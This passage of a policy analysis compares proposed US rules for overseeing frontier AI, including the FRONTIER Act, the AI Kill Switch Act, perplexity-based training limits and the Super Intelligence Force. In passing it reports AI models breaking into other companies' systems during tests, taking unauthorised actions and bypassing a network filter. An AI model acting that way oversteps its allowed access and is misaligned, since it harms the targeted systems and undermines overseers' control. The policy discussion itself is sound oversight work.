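| FRONTIER Act | Serious incidents, catastrophic risk (including from internal use), and release | A new official in the Commerce Department | Yes | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside testing | The Department of Homeland Security | Yes | The department | In a House committee |
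| AI Incident Reporting Act | A report of a serious incident reaching the Commerce Department | Congressional leaders and committees | Yes | The notice itself gives no such power | A bill in August |
| Framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Use of AI to develop new models | The federal government | Only if lawmakers adopt it | It centres on disclosure | A nonprofit's proposal, October |
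| Jakub Pachocki's common limits | A model reaching an agreed level of ability | Other developers, at least | By commitment | Developers would stop themselves | A proposal with no first limit yet |

The FRONTIER Act came out of a larger draft. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, called it potentially the first comprehensive federal system for governing AI. The draft would have made large developers report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. They introduced the safety rules as the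 FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

### What should trigger a briefing?

If developers must notify an overseer when training begins, the overseer can learn about a model before the developer has spent much on it. The usual trigger is the amount of computing, because a developer can work it out in advance. The governance consultant Michelle De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) treats computing as a first screen, not a measure of danger. Developers can design a run to stay below the threshold, better algorithms need less computing, and later training can add abilities with little extra computing.

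The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly addresses the last problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that large. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to announce each new run. Large developers would register once, so officials would know which companies to watch but not what they were training.

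Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would take effect during pre-training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, he wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, which OpenAI published for its own models, so a limit on either also limits the other.

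Suppose developers agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a limit invented for this example. A company whose best model was at 0.76, as OpenAI's recent one was, could keep training until its next model reached 0.70. It would then have to stop and wait, before it had paid for reinforcement learning or any employee had used the model. No other proposal in the table would stop a company this early.

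Companies would have to be held to a common test, because a model's score depends on the text it has to predict. Developers normally want a low score, but one that wanted to keep training could get a high score by choosing text its model predicts badly. A model can also gain abilities from new tools without predicting text any better, which may be why Pachocki included other measurements. He didn't specify the first limit or when it would start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Sam Altman backed the idea and added that developers should share norms for attacking one another's safety cases by the time a model is first used.

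Internal use is a later trigger for briefings, but by then the developer has test results to report. ARI's framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic redacted this kind of evidence from METR's public study of how much AI was speeding up its research.

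The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to report catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their safety frameworks would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, but the developers would still make that decision.

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out unreleased models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack, which began inside a test of a model it had not released. The testing exception would probably also exclude the breaches at Anthropic and one that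 Meta disclosed in August. Nolan reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation that an outside firm, Irregular, had misconfigured.

Other proposals tie disclosure to a planned release. In 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make the most powerful developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testing would resemble the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, but it would be mandatory. Under either, testing could begin after a developer's staff had already used a model for months.

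### Who should receive the report?

Who receives a report affects what expertise is applied to it and who can question the result. The NSA decides which models the executive order covers, and it has unusual expertise in hacking. Trahan, however, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports, write the rules and license outside verifiers.

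Putting the job in a civilian department would not guarantee openness. The Commerce Department issued the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and outsiders could not see what standard it had applied. The FRONTIER Act would add some openness by making companies publish redacted audit reports and letting state attorneys general request incident reports. But it would be slow to start, because the new official would need to write the licensing rules before any verifier could begin work.

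For the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time would probably learn of a problem before the official did. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. It would therefore have both continuous access and a direct route to a person with the power to act, which METR's team at Anthropic lacks.

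Congress would hear less. Under the FRONTIER Act, legislators would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary used the power. As De Mooy describes it, the AI Incident Reporting Act would involve them earlier by requiring the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. They could then hold hearings or demand documents. They would still hear after the incident, whereas the defence committees must receive 30 days' notice before a special access programme starts.

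If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act unchanged, a company might have to report the same incident to two departments, each with its own definition of an incident and its own power to order a halt.

### Binding duties and the power to stop

A president cannot easily create a binding reporting system alone. De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot impose new mandatory rules or penalties unless it uses powers Congress has already granted. The main candidate for such a power is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its 2023 reporting requirement. Otherwise the government has to rely on companies' cooperation, or on their fear of what it might do under another law.

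The FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed power to stop work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that was "present or impending". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

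A regulator with these powers could halt a dangerous model before its developer's staff used it. It could do little about a less severe problem, such as a monitoring system that missed too many bad actions but did not yet pose an imminent risk of disaster. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for closing such gaps early. On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

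Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go further by requiring AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every 10 years. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Companies could not opt out, but the government would need many more skilled testers than it has now.

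### What has happened to the bills?

LegiScan's *US HB9925*, which predates Trahan's rewrite, shows the FRONTIER Act still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other bills from the original package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

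Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan still had not released the text of her changes by 29 November. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. Her biggest change would keep stronger state laws in force, so California could continue to require reports that federal law did not.

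Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats could wait and write a stricter bill, but President Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends and is also drafting a broader one on testing, audits and disclosure.

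### The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the force's charter was adopted, which would move the date to 12 February.

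Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

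The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Two days later Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. No design for Michael's system appears to have become public since.

Under the system Stan describes, officials would learn that something had gone wrong, but not that a company had given its staff a much stronger model. The Force would need a separate rule for that.

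Some in the administration may also resist any binding rule. The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's, and one of its jobs is to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Leaks, theft and political pressure

The Congressional Research Service has warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. AI companies also worry about their trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to set up a secure way to receive assessments and protect trade secrets, and it would let companies redact what they publish. But incident reports could also leak from the office of any state attorney general who opted in to receive them.

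A company can give an early briefing without handing over the model. It can report when training will start, how it will guard the weights and what its tests found, and it can let inspectors examine the model on the company's computers. A thief who obtained such a report could learn about weaknesses in the company's defences but would not have the model. The risk is greater when a government takes a copy for testing.

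De Mooy worries most that officials could use what they learn, and their power to delay a launch, to reward or punish companies. She thinks security reviews are reasonable in principle but objects to a process that depends on relationships, citing the 19 days for which Anthropic's models were shut down and the roughly 100 organisations that got early access without published criteria. She proposes a maximum review period, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a defined legal power. Officials would have to explain each decision in writing, and the company could appeal to another authority.

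The FRONTIER Act contains several of these protections. The Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and a federal court could review the order. These limits still leave room for pressure. One provisional order could cover the whole 19-day shutdown, and a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. The bill would also be the only route for federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, but that might not prevent an export control order on other grounds.

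Trahan's planned changes intensify this conflict. Officials who can order companies to fix ordinary weaknesses can prevent more harm, but they also get more opportunities to pressure a company they dislike.

### False alarms and small developers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on definitions and measurements that do not exist. For example, experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the government had not decided which incidents companies must report.

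Even counting incidents is difficult. Britain's AI Security Institute said the 19 unauthorised actions that models took in its July tests came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, so one reporting rule could produce 19 reports where another produced three or four. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable even if no one is hurt, but officials might disagree about whether an agent that bypassed a network filter was out of control.

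Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, accepts that AI is hard to measure and argues that lawmakers should not fix one testing method in law. He would let licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those whose work failed. His organisation developed and promotes this model, so it is not neutral. OpenAI's Jason Kwon gave a simpler answer after the Medicare breach, saying it was better to inform people even with partial information. A brief private notice does little harm if it proves unnecessary, but a mistaken stop order could cost millions. The law can therefore set a low threshold for telling an official and a much higher one for halting work.

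Another common objection is the burden on companies. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in March that overly restrictive rules "not calibrated for risk" could invite legal challenges. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, replies that it targets only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's thresholds support his claim, since a developer has the heavier duties only if it has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

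The revenue test can miss companies that work in secret. A company that kept its models for its own research and sold almost nothing could spend $20 billion without counting as a "large" developer. It would have to report incidents, but not the catastrophic risks of internal use. A test based on spending alone would cover it without affecting small companies.

Nolan reported that some smaller developers instead fear being left out. An exemption would save them paperwork, but their models would lack the government approval that customers might look for.

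### Delay to defenders and secret rules

Rules that delay a new model can delay the people who would use it to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI made this argument about GPT-5.6, and so did the cybersecurity experts who wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restored. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness".

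The objection applies more to some duties than to others. A company that reports the start of training or internal use can keep working while officials read the report. A review that holds back a launch does delay defenders, though officials can limit the delay by first giving the model to the people who protect hospitals, banks and power networks. Pachocki's limits would delay defenders most, because nobody would train the stronger model until monitoring had improved.

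ARI and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both object to keeping them secret. The best argument for secrecy is about keeping the government's tests secret, not its rules.

De Mooy argues that governments have long published their thresholds for control while keeping their methods of assessment classified. Export rules, for example, stated how strong encryption or how powerful computer hardware had to be to require a licence. For AI, the government could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, how long the review may last and who makes the decision. It could also report each year how many models it had reviewed and what it had decided, and promptly announce any restriction.

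She would also require officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report. If the failures continued, the review programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.
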